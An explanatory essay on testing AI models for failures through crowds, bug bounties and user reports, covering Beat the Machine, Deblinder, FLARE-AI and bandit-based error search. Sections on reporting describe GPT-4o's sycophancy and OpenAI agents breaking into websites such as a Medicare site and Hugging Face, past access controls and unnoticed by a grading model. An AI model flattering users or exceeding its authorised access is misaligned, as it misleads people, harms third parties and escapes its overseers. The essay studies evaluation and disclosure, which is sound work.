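# Testing AI models with outside crowds before release

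## What proactive testing is

Proactive testing means searching for inputs on which an AI model fails, instead of waiting for failures to appear in use. The testers are often people outside the development team, such as paid workers on a crowdsourcing site, security researchers, or members of the public who enter a contest. Developers and researchers have used the approach on web page filters, sentiment classifiers (programs that judge whether a sentence sounds positive or negative), and more recently chatbots and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools).

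Suppose a developer has a model that scores well and must decide whether to release it. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) describe an eyeglass detector for passport control, where travellers have to take their glasses off for the photograph. The airport is imaginary, but they trained a real detector on a public collection of celebrity headshots, and it was over 99% accurate. That accuracy doesn't show how well the detector would work on tired people at a kiosk under airport lighting. The developer can install it and let travellers report its mistakes, as she does in the story, or she can ask a crowd to look for mistakes first. Installing it right away costs little but leaves travellers to deal with the errors. Using a crowd costs money and delays the release, and the expense is worth it only if the crowd finds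 errors that matter.

### Why a good test score can mislead

A figure like 99% is usually a score on a fixed test set, a collection of labelled examples chosen in advance. Developers commonly train a model on most of a body of data and hold back the rest for testing. The test examples therefore resemble the training examples, so a model trained on celebrity portraits is also tested on celebrity portraits. In *Challenge AI's Mind*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2018) interviewed five people at an IT company who worked on sentiment classifiers. One of them, who tested his models by comparing them with rival methods on an open dataset, said that for real use "current testing would not be enough" and pointed out that such testing assumes test data and training data are alike.

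Aroyo and Paritosh (2021), in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, observe that many test sets consist of items that are easy to judge, such as photographs with one obvious subject, and lack the ambiguous scenes that are common in real life. A model can do very badly on a whole class of images without lowering its score if the test set contains none of them.

Rare cases barely affect a model's average score, even when the test set includes them. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) works through the numbers for a filter that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If a filter is right 95% of the time on both hateful and harmless pages, and it checks 20,000 random pages, about 20 will be hateful and it will miss one of them. It will also wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless pages. A reviewer would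 have to read about 20,000 pages to find a single example of the error the advertiser cares about most. Yet if the filter missed all 20 hateful pages, its overall accuracy would drop by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

Even a test set that matches real use perfectly can also be too small to catch rare behaviours. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while the models in service answer billions a day. If each query has a probability *p* of producing some bad behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries, but a billion queries in service would produce it about a thousand times.

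Jones and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. A test query that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth try, so they estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows, and extend the curve. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases they tried. The method can make up for a test set that is too small, but not for one that is unlike real use, because it assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the queries in service. Developers use crowds to find the unfamiliar inputs that such a test set lacks.

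### Systematic failures, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

A systematic failure is a group of similar inputs on which the model errs much more often than it does overall. For example, a smartwatch might miscount steps whenever its wearer runs on a treadmill. If a watch instead drops a step now and then for no discernible reason, its maker can't learn what to fix from any single error. Cabrera and colleagues note that developers often have thousands of errors to read through, many of them one-offs like these, so they need several examples of the same problem before they can call it a pattern.

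The other two terms depend on confidence, the number that many models attach to an answer as an estimate of how likely it is to be right. A known unknown is an input that the model gets wrong with low confidence, such as a blurry photograph of a dog that it labels "cat" at 55%. Developers handle these through active learning, in which they send the low-confidence photographs to a person for labelling. An unknown unknown is an input that the model gets wrong with high confidence, such as a photograph of a fox that it labels "cat" at 99%. In the scheme that Aroyo and Paritosh describe, developers don't send high-confidence photographs to a person, so the mistake remains until someone notices it by chance or looks for it.

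Cabrera and colleagues use "systematic failure" and "unknown unknown" interchangeably, but the terms differ. A systematic failure is a pattern of errors on a group of inputs, whatever confidence the model reports. An eyeglass detector, for example, might get most backlit faces wrong and report low confidence every time. This would be a systematic failure made up entirely of known unknowns, and the developer could find it without a crowd by sorting the results by confidence. Groups of unknown unknowns, which are errors the model makes with high confidence, are harder to find.

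### Active or passive, before or after release

A search for a model's failures is active when someone creates or looks for inputs to make the model fail, and passive when people use the model for their own purposes and the developer records what goes wrong. Both kinds of search happen before and after release, but the word "proactive" suggests "early", so people often confuse how a search works with when it happens.

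| | Before general release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Active search | Crowd test: outsiders try to make an unreleased model or safeguard fail | Bug bounty on a released product: a standing offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report |
| Passive search | Limited trial: a small group uses the model as usual while the developer logs the results | User reports: customers tell the developer about errors they run into |

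A test's name does not reliably indicate where it belongs in the table. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bug bounty before release, in which the company invited researchers to attack safeguards it had not yet deployed publicly. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) instead covers products that people already use.

An episode from April 2025 is an example of both passive cells. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, did well on the company's test sets. It also did well in a limited trial with a small number of users, which tracked measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers inside the company felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on a Friday. By Sunday, early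 use and feedback had made it clear that the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and on Monday the company began to withdraw it. No test in the release process had tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The trial took place early enough to prevent the release, but it failed to do so because its users liked the model and their ratings were most of the evidence the company had.

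A more general weakness of passive search is that it depends on failures coming to light by themselves. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, where the customer eventually complains about the charge, with a hateful page that a filter has passed as harmless. Usually nobody reports the page to the filter's owner.

A developer can also run a passive search before release, without live users. In OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's replies, has the candidate model write new ones, and searches those for misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release for 60 pairings of a type of misbehaviour with a release, drawn from three versions of GPT-5. The two sets of rates agreed closely, with a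 correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that agreement was easy to achieve because many rates hardly changed from one model to the next. Where a rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the old model's rate was a better predictor than the simulation in six of nine cases. Where it changed by more, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the simulation was more accurate in eight of eleven cases.

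The same work distinguishes two purposes that testing before release tends to mix: seeing how a model responds under stress, in situations that would seldom arise, and predicting how it will behave in ordinary use. Active search suits stress testing. Testers choose inputs that look likely to cause trouble, so the share of attempts that produce a failure does not measure how often customers will encounter it. Replayed conversations can be used to estimate that frequency, but they contain only what users have already thought to ask.

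Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company put its model Claude Fable 5 through outside adversarial testing before releasing it in June 2026. A public bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours of effort, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, which cites the model's system card, the developer's description of its safety tests. Readers can learn the scale of the testing from these totals, but little about who the testers were or what they tried.

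Much of the fuller public evidence on crowd testing comes from models already released. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest against 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were already on the market. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public bounty on agents in production. This affects how well the results apply to unreleased models. Developers have normally tested and repaired a model before releasing it, so a crowd that attacks a released model is looking for failures the developer missed. The same crowd might find more failures, and easier ones, in an unrepaired model. It might also do worse, because it would not have had months of everyday use to learn how the model behaves.

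### Origin of the term

The proposal dates from 2011, when Attenberg and colleagues argued that the owners of a model should "actively seek" its errors instead of waiting for them to "emerge". They compared this to companies hiring hackers to break into their systems, and they built a game that paid people to find web pages a filter got wrong. In 2018 Fu and colleagues, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and IBM Research, named the approach "proactive testing" and built a system for trying it on a sentiment classifier. Unlike a fixed test set, their system let the crowd keep adding new examples and let developers request more of a particular kind, such as sentences that mix praise with complaint.

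Cabrera and colleagues call proactive testing "crowd auditing", while AI companies mostly speak of red teaming, in which people or programs play an adversary trying to make a system misbehave. Red teaming by outsiders is one form of proactive testing, but a tester need not play an adversary. Someone who types an ordinary sentence with a "but" in the middle to see whether a classifier labels it correctly is also doing proactive testing.

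### The stages of a test

Fu and colleagues divided their system into four parts: generating errors, validating them, sorting them into categories and analysing them. A full test has eight stages, including the work before and after these parts.

1. The organisers recruit testers.
2. They set the task, which means telling the testers what counts as a failure, what access they will have to the model and what they can earn.
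3. The testers generate failures by trying inputs on the model, and with each one they submit they may include a failure report, a description of how or why the model failed on that input.
4. Validators, who may be people or programs, check whether each submission is real, and the ones they confirm are validated failures.
5. The organisers categorise the validated failures by what the inputs have in common, so that systematic failures stand out from one-off errors.
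6. They measure the success rate, which is validated failures divided by attempts, and state whether an "attempt" means every input a tester tried or only the ones submitted for judging.
7. The developers repair the model or its safeguards, for example by training it on more examples of the kind that failed.
8. Testers try the repaired model again, to see whether the old failures persist and whether the repair has caused new ones.

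## What reports from users reveal and miss

Users run into failures that no tester would have thought to look for. This is a better reason to learn from their complaints than the money saved by not running a crowd test.

### The case for learning from deployment

OpenAI releases models in steps and learns from how people use them, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Users try far more things than a test can cover. One practitioner whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed had built a system that tracked hands on video, and it tended to fail when a hand was at the edge of the screen. The practitioner attributed this to training data that mostly showed the hand in the middle. A test set held back from the same data would also have had few hands at the edge, but people using a real camera soon move their hands there.

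Users can also notice a kind of failure that the developer has no test for, as they did with GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025), some users posted online that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks, while others posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. A few made up absurd or sinister prompts to demonstrate the problem, a practice that Dai and colleagues liken to informal red teaming.

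Some failures take weeks to develop. In the spring of 2025, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises, which they called spiritual delusions and blamed on ChatGPT. Many of these had been going on for weeks, so a tester who had an hour with a model could not have reproduced them. It might also take someone other than the user to see what was happening. Dai and colleagues give a sample report from a person who says the model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

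Rare failures that affect one group show up only after a great many people have used a model. Dai and colleagues give the example of VAERS, the system through which people in the United States report suspected side effects of vaccines. After the COVID-19 vaccines came into use, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and at first discussed it as a risk to patients in general. Later analysis of the VAERS reports indicated that the extra risk was limited to younger men.

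Tests done before release also go out of date. People find new uses for a model, the developer changes it, and its inputs become less like the data it was trained on. For example, an airport might replace its lighting a year after installing an eyeglass detector, and a crowd testing the detector before release could not have tried it under the new lighting.

This is a strong case for collecting user reports, and developers who run crowd tests should collect them too. But reports can replace a crowd test only if users notice the errors and report them, and the developer understands the reports, before the errors do much harm.

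### From complaints to a diagnosis

Researchers have most closely studied how to make sense of the reports. When ordinary software crashes, it often leaves a record of the code that failed, and one good bug report may be enough to fix it. A model leaves no such record, so Cabrera and colleagues collected many failure reports and built Deblinder, a program that helps developers find patterns in them.

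The researchers asked for different reports depending on the task. For a model that captions photographs, they asked people *how* the caption was wrong, because captions go wrong in many ways, such as mentioning a tennis ball when the dog has a frisbee. An eyeglass detector can only be wrong in one way on a given photograph, so they asked people *why* they thought it had failed, and the answers mentioned things like rimless or reflective glasses. The researchers also tried asking for short tags, but found that only full sentences captured actions and complicated features of an image.

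The reports came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw three images and earned $1 for about five minutes' work. The workers produced 163 reports on the eyeglass detector and 55 on the captioning model.

Deblinder extracts key phrases from the reports and counts them. It then converts each phrase to a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for phrases with similar meanings, and reduces these lists to positions on a two-dimensional map. Related phrases appear close together, and common ones are in larger type. On the eyeglass map, "thin", "transparent" and "rims" were near "glasses", while "helmet" and "hat" were together elsewhere. On the captioning map, "frisbee" was prominent because the model's captions for many images of standing dogs mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there.

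The developer clicks on a phrase, reads the reports behind it and gathers those that seem to describe the same problem. She uses these to form a hypothesis, for instance that the detector misses glasses with clear frames. The reports alone can't confirm it. They describe only failures, so the detector might be getting most clear frames right. They also contain people's guesses about the cause, which may be wrong. The people with clear frames might all have been wearing them low on the face, and that position might have caused the errors.

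To test the hypothesis, the developer searches the photo site Flickr for new pictures of people in clear glasses and runs the detector on them to see whether the pattern holds beyond the reported cases. She can also take a photograph that the detector got wrong, darken the frames in an image editor and run the detector again. If the answer changes, the frames probably mattered.

Ten practitioners tried Deblinder on the eyeglass reports. Eight were doctoral candidates and two were developers at software companies.

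| Suspected systematic failure | Practitioners who named it |
|---|---|
| Thin, clear or missing rims | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
| Eyes covered | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Glasses in an odd position | 1 |

The agreement on rims suggests that Deblinder highlights whatever is most common in a set of reports. It is weaker evidence that the detector had trouble with rims, since all ten people read the same 163 reports in sessions of at most an hour.

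Cabrera and colleagues got better evidence by retraining the detector. They trained it on random subsets of the original celebrity photographs and added one of three sets of images:

- 600 more photographs from the same celebrity collection
- 644 untargeted images from the web, of people with and without glasses
- 673 targeted images from the web, showing clear glasses or partly covered faces, the failures that practitioners had named most often

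They compared the results by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the glasses and rarely detects glasses that aren't there. The targeted images gave the best score at almost every size of training set. The untargeted web images also did better than extra celebrity photographs, so part of the improvement came from using a different source of pictures. The failure reports account only for the gap between the targeted and untargeted images. The benefit of adding images shrank as the training set grew, which is unsurprising when a few hundred pictures are added to tens of thousands. The scores also cover the whole test set, so they don't show how many clear-framed glasses the retrained detector still missed.

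Cabrera and colleagues already had labelled photographs that the detector had got wrong, and they paid workers to explain the errors. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can describe a failure in a useful way, but it leaves out the most important step for a developer who hopes to rely on users, which is finding the errors. It did not test whether travellers at a kiosk would notice an error, or stop to write about it.

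The practitioners most often found that the detector missed glasses. A traveller whose rimless glasses go undetected has her picture taken and walks on. A traveller without glasses has a reason to complain if the machine refuses to photograph her. Reports from the kiosk would probably be mostly about wrongful refusals, although the airport installed the detector to prevent photos of people wearing glasses.

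### Errors that users don't report

The traveller in rimless glasses could see the error if she looked for it, but in other cases even a willing reporter can't. Cabrera and colleagues concluded from their interviews that failure reports work only where people understand both the model's inputs and its outputs, which generally rules out financial data and raw signals. Experts can sometimes report failures instead, as radiologists might for a model that reads X-rays, but then the developer depends on a small group of busy people.

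Some errors can't be detected from any single case. Dai and colleagues imagine a bank whose loan model turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which could have had a good reason. Only a comparison across many applicants would expose the problem.

An error may harm someone who isn't a user. Suppose a doctor uses an AI program to write up appointments, and it keeps making mistakes about complications in pregnancy. The doctor has access to any "report a problem" button in the software, but the patient may never see the notes.

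Many people who notice a failure don't know where to report it. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) talked to researchers who look for flaws in AI systems and found that many had never heard of the reporting channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary customers are unlikely to know more. Outside researchers may also be afraid to report what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave points out that trying to get harmful outputs from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that it is often unclear whether the legal protections for security research apply.

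User reports are a skewed sample of a model's failures. Dai and colleagues argue that OpenAI responded quickly to sycophancy partly because it was easy to post about. It affected nearly everyone, the examples were funny or alarming, and likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had seen the same thing. Reddit users' stories of spiritual delusions appeared at about the same time, but by June 2025 OpenAI had published nothing comparable about them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were harder to address because OpenAI couldn't fix them by going back to an older model. They also speculate that long personal stories in Reddit threads don't add up to a visible total the way reposts do. They have no direct evidence of why OpenAI acted in one case and not the other. Still, a failure that badly affects a few people and is hard to post about could easily go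 on for a long time.

### Harm before anyone knows

A user's report can prevent later failures, but not the one it describes. Failures can also take months to become known. After one of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page for unauthorised actions by its agents. By mid-October the page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them.

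The best documented case is the breach of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

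| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the site | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the site was vulnerable | 88 |

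The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

Part of the delay arose because OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 54 days. It eventually found the breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but then did not tell the agency for at least another 29 days.

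The agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so there were no customers to complain about it. A crowd test before release might not have prevented the breach either, because the agent did the damage while the company was still training and evaluating its models. The episode is relevant here because the agency it harmed, Services Australia, wasn't using the agent and didn't know that it had been on the site, and so had nothing to report.

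iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that the agent in the Hugging Face case hacked for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Automated checks also missed things. Forlini describes an agent that got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI had a second model grading the agent's work, but it did not consistently flag what the agent had done.

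Even when a developer's staff know about a failure, the public may not hear of it. A group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI has since become more open, and in September it published six cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By the start of October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

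OpenAI also changed how it looks for such failures, using two measures that don't depend on victims reporting them. It now blocks models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and it monitors all of its evaluation and reinforcement learning traffic for misbehaviour. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.)

### Attempts to improve reporting

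Several public databases collect AI failures. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. Dai and colleagues note that the entries tend to be news events and may involve any AI system. One entry, for instance, records that the New Orleans police had used banned facial recognition software. These databases show that a kind of harm happens, but they are too coarse to show that a particular model has started failing a particular group of people.

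Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting". People affected by one specific system send reports to an administrator, who combines them over time to look for patterns and acts when a serious one appears. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

Combining reports matters because a complaints system can work well for individuals and still miss the larger problem. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires an answer. It doesn't analyse the complaints together, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the collection as a whole. Academics who did analyse the complaints together found troubling trends. By contrast, staff at VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, check whether reports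 of a given side effect are arriving more often than expected, which is how doctors first learned of several side effects.

Report totals are hard to interpret because some groups may be readier to complain than others. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants but sends in 25% of the complaints about unfair refusals. Its members then complain three times as often as everyone else, since 25/10 is three times 75/90. They might be unfairly refused three times as often, or they might just be readier to complain. Dai and three co-authors had earlier proposed a method that assumes a limit on how much the readiness to report can vary. If no group is more than twice as ready to complain as another, the group in the example must be unfairly refused at least one and a half times as often as everyone else. The method repeats its test as new reports arrive and keeps the risk of a false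 alarm below a chosen level. Anyone using it has to justify the assumed limit from other evidence, because the conclusion depends on it.

Dai and colleagues knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI in June 2025. The closest precedents were surveys with a narrower purpose. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used an extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's own recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share, and people who didn't speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. Fairfare, a project that pooled data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, did lead to legislation. Dai and colleagues also warn that people might flood the system with false reports, a developer in charge of it could ignore or hide the results, and an outside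 group in charge might run out of money.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends borrowing three practices from software security to help researchers get the flaws they find fixed. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form. Developers would set up programmes to receive the reports, and they would promise to neither sue people who test in good faith nor close their accounts. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), the group also wants a central body to track known flaws and what developers do about them, because models with similar designs or training data often share flaws. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may leave it unfixed at many others.

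FLARE-AI, which some of the same people released on 1 July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. To design it, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Most asked for the model's name but not which version it was or whether the person had used it through a website or inside another product. Developers need these details to reproduce a problem. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors.

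A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it can be a crime even as evidence. Everyone else fills in six required fields and can complete as many as 30. The site turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read and suggests which developers, security agencies and databases should receive it. The reporter decides who gets the file and can keep it without sending it to anyone.

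One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has long handled flaws in ordinary software. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if a flaw warrants it, contact all the companies affected. They can also add the flaw to the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

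FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it came out. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. They were still building the other connections and had not measured whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Like the eyeglass study, their trial began with known failures, since security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found.

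A report may achieve nothing even if it reaches the right company. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many of the leading developers, so his reports get more attention than most. In his experience the companies listen, but they dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. FLARE-AI gives reporters no extra leverage over the companies. The EU's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk systems, but FLARE-AI's reports aren't in the form that regulators need.

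## Paying people to find a model's confident errors

Better reporting channels can't help with errors that nobody notices, such as a hateful page that a filter has passed as harmless. Attenberg and colleagues built their 2011 game, Beat the Machine, for models like this filter. The developer learns whether a page is hateful only if she pays someone to look at it, and the pages that matter most are rare. Some kinds of hate speech are especially rare, such as hatred of dwarves or of data miners, though they mention real cases of both. A developer who has never thought of either is unlikely to have trained her filter on them.

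### The cost of checking pages at random

Ipeirotis (2011) explains in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* how the game came about. Advertisers wanted filters for particular subjects, sometimes within days. An airline, for instance, didn't want its ads next to news of plane crashes. To gather training data quickly, Ipeirotis and his co-workers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find example pages. The workers had no reason to look for anything new, and after a while they were sending in pages much like those already collected. The resulting filters scored very well on held-back pages from the same collection but were confidently wrong about kinds of page that the collection lacked.

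A developer could look for these failures by checking pages at random, but she would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one that the hate speech filter described earlier had missed. If she skipped the pages the filter flagged, she would still have to read about 19,000. (Attenberg and colleagues report a "95% error rate" for this filter, but their figures are consistent only if 95% is its accuracy.)

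Ipeirotis's slides include prices for a similar job, rating websites for adult content. A student intern checked 200 sites an hour for $15, while Mechanical Turk workers checked 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, finding one missed page would cost $1,500 with interns or $96 on Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk price covers only one opinion per page, and some workers are careless or dishonest. One worker rated 99% of the pornographic sites as suitable for a general audience.

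### Four versions of the game

In the first version, testers on Mechanical Turk entered the addresses of pages they thought the filter would get wrong. They earned one cent for every five pages, plus up to 50 cents for each real error. Trusted validators then judged the pages. They were freelancers in the live system and student interns in the experiments. Testers waited a few minutes to a few hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well.

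The second version showed the filter's answer immediately and asked the tester whether it was right. A tester who disagreed could submit the page for provisional points, which turned into cash once the validators confirmed the error. Testers could now learn from each attempt, but they used this to find the easiest errors, which were harmless pages that the filter had flagged as hateful. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and always saying the filter was wrong.

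Attenberg and colleagues then split the game into two tasks. In one, testers looked only for offensive pages that the filter passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it flagged. The split directed testers to the rare errors that advertisers cared about and prevented some of the cheating. In the first task, the program could immediately reject any page that the filter clearly rated as hateful, so testers gained nothing by calling it harmless and hoping a validator would agree.

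The last change made the bonus grow with the filter's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents for a mistake made at close to 100% confidence. A flat bonus gives testers no reason to look for an error made at 99% confidence rather than one made at 55%, which the developer could have found without them. Testers also got a small bonus for pages that the filter classified correctly but with low confidence, such as a hateful page that it rated 60% likely to be hateful.

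### What the testers found

Attenberg and colleagues tried the game on two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. They compared it with a common way of checking a classifier, a stratified sample, which they made by dividing the confidence scale into equal bands and drawing the same number of pages from each. Such a sample contains many more low-confidence pages than a random one, so it usually turns up more errors.

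| Classifier | Errors among testers' submissions | Errors in the stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |

The errors also differed in how confident the filter had been. In a quarter of those that testers found, it had been 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the stratified samples were on pages where it had been unsure.

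A quarter of 27% is about one submission in 15. For 15 submissions, a developer would pay about four bonuses, or $2 at most. Having an intern judge all 15 pages at the rate in Ipeirotis's slides would add a little over $1. Finding a missed page of the worst kind would therefore cost a few dollars, compared with the $96 or $1,500 it would cost to find a missed page of any kind by random checking. This is a rough estimate, but even if it is far off, paying for submissions would still cost less than random checking.

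### Pages that testers tried and dropped

The comparison between 27% and 9% is less reliable. Testers saw the filter's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so they could drop a page the filter got right and try another. The 27% probably leaves out these abandoned attempts, while the stratified sample counted every page the interns inspected.

If testers tried three pages for each one they submitted, their success rate for hate speech would be 9% of the pages they tried, the same as the interns'. For adult content, their advantage over the interns would disappear at about 1.6 pages tried per submission. A developer who pays by the submission may not mind, because she doesn't pay for abandoned attempts. But the published rates can't show whether people are good at guessing where a model will fail, because they leave those attempts out.

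Still, 27% is surprisingly low. Testers had already seen the filter's answer, so they should have been right most of the time when they called it wrong, yet nearly three-quarters of their submissions weren't errors. The base payment and the bonus for hesitant answers gave them some reason to submit other pages. Some testers may have cheated, and others may have honestly disagreed with the validators. Attenberg and colleagues don't say how much each factor contributed.

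The figures for the stratified samples are also somewhat arbitrary. Attenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could have raised these figures by drawing more pages from the low-confidence bands, but they would then have found more known unknowns and fewer unknown unknowns. Ipeirotis instead puts the testers' rate at 10 to 100 times the classifier's base error rate. The difference in severity is better evidence that the game worked than any of these ratios, since its purpose was to find confident errors.

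### Whether the errors formed patterns

Unrelated errors would be of little use to a developer. To see whether the errors had something in common, Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model to tell offensive pages from harmless ones, using only some of the pages that testers had shown the original filter to get wrong. The new model did well on the rest of those pages, and they concluded that the errors were systematic. A model trained and tested on pages from the stratified sample did less well. Each model was also poor at classifying the other's pages, which suggests that the game and the sample had found different kinds of error.

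The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. Since the original filter was wrong about every page in the testers' collection, the right answer was always the opposite of the filter's. The new model could have scored well by learning to reverse the filter's answers, even if the errors had nothing else in common. This would be easiest on pages where the filter was very confident, and the testers' collection had many of those.

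Ipeirotis's slides contain a more direct sign of patterns. When testers found a hole in the filter, such as pornography in several languages, they kept going back to it. A hole that keeps producing errors is almost by definition a systematic failure. But reusing the same hole also inflates the error count, and Ipeirotis proposed paying less for errors the developer could already predict. His team couldn't fix the existing classifier just by adding the errors testers had found, because that made it worse.

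### Letting an algorithm choose the examples

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) objected in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* that Beat the Machine left people to do all the searching without help. In their method, an algorithm picks the examples and a person only labels them. The algorithm starts with unlabelled items for which the model has given a particular answer, such as "cat", with more than 65% confidence. It sorts these into groups with similar features and confidence, on the assumption that errors caused by gaps in the training data will cluster in a few groups.

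The algorithm then treats each group like a slot machine with an unknown payout, as in a multi-armed bandit problem. It first has one item from each group labelled and scores one point for each error, minus a charge for the labelling. It then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest total when its average score so far is added to an allowance for uncertainty, which is larger for groups sampled less. The average favours groups that have already produced errors, and the allowance keeps the algorithm from neglecting the others too early. Because labelled items leave their group, the algorithm gives old results less weight as the group shrinks.

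To test the method, Lakkaraju and colleagues deliberately left gaps in the training data. They trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black, so that it would mistake pale dogs for cats. The algorithm soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and mostly ignored the white cats, which the classifier got right. It scored better than choosing items at random, and better than picking the least confident items or those least like the training data. They also tested it on three collections of text, including one in which a model trained on electronics reviews had to judge book reviews. These experiments show that the method can find a large gap when the features describe it well. A smaller gap, or one that cuts across the groups, would be harder to find.

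Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, pointed out that a method that scores every error equally has no reason to look for new kinds. On the cat and dog pictures (with a classifier that had never seen a black cat), the best strategy under such scoring returned near-duplicates, mostly striped tabbies near a cage. They proposed scoring a set of errors by how much of the collection it covers:

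score = sum over all items *x* of (confidence in *x*) × (similarity of *x* to the nearest error found)

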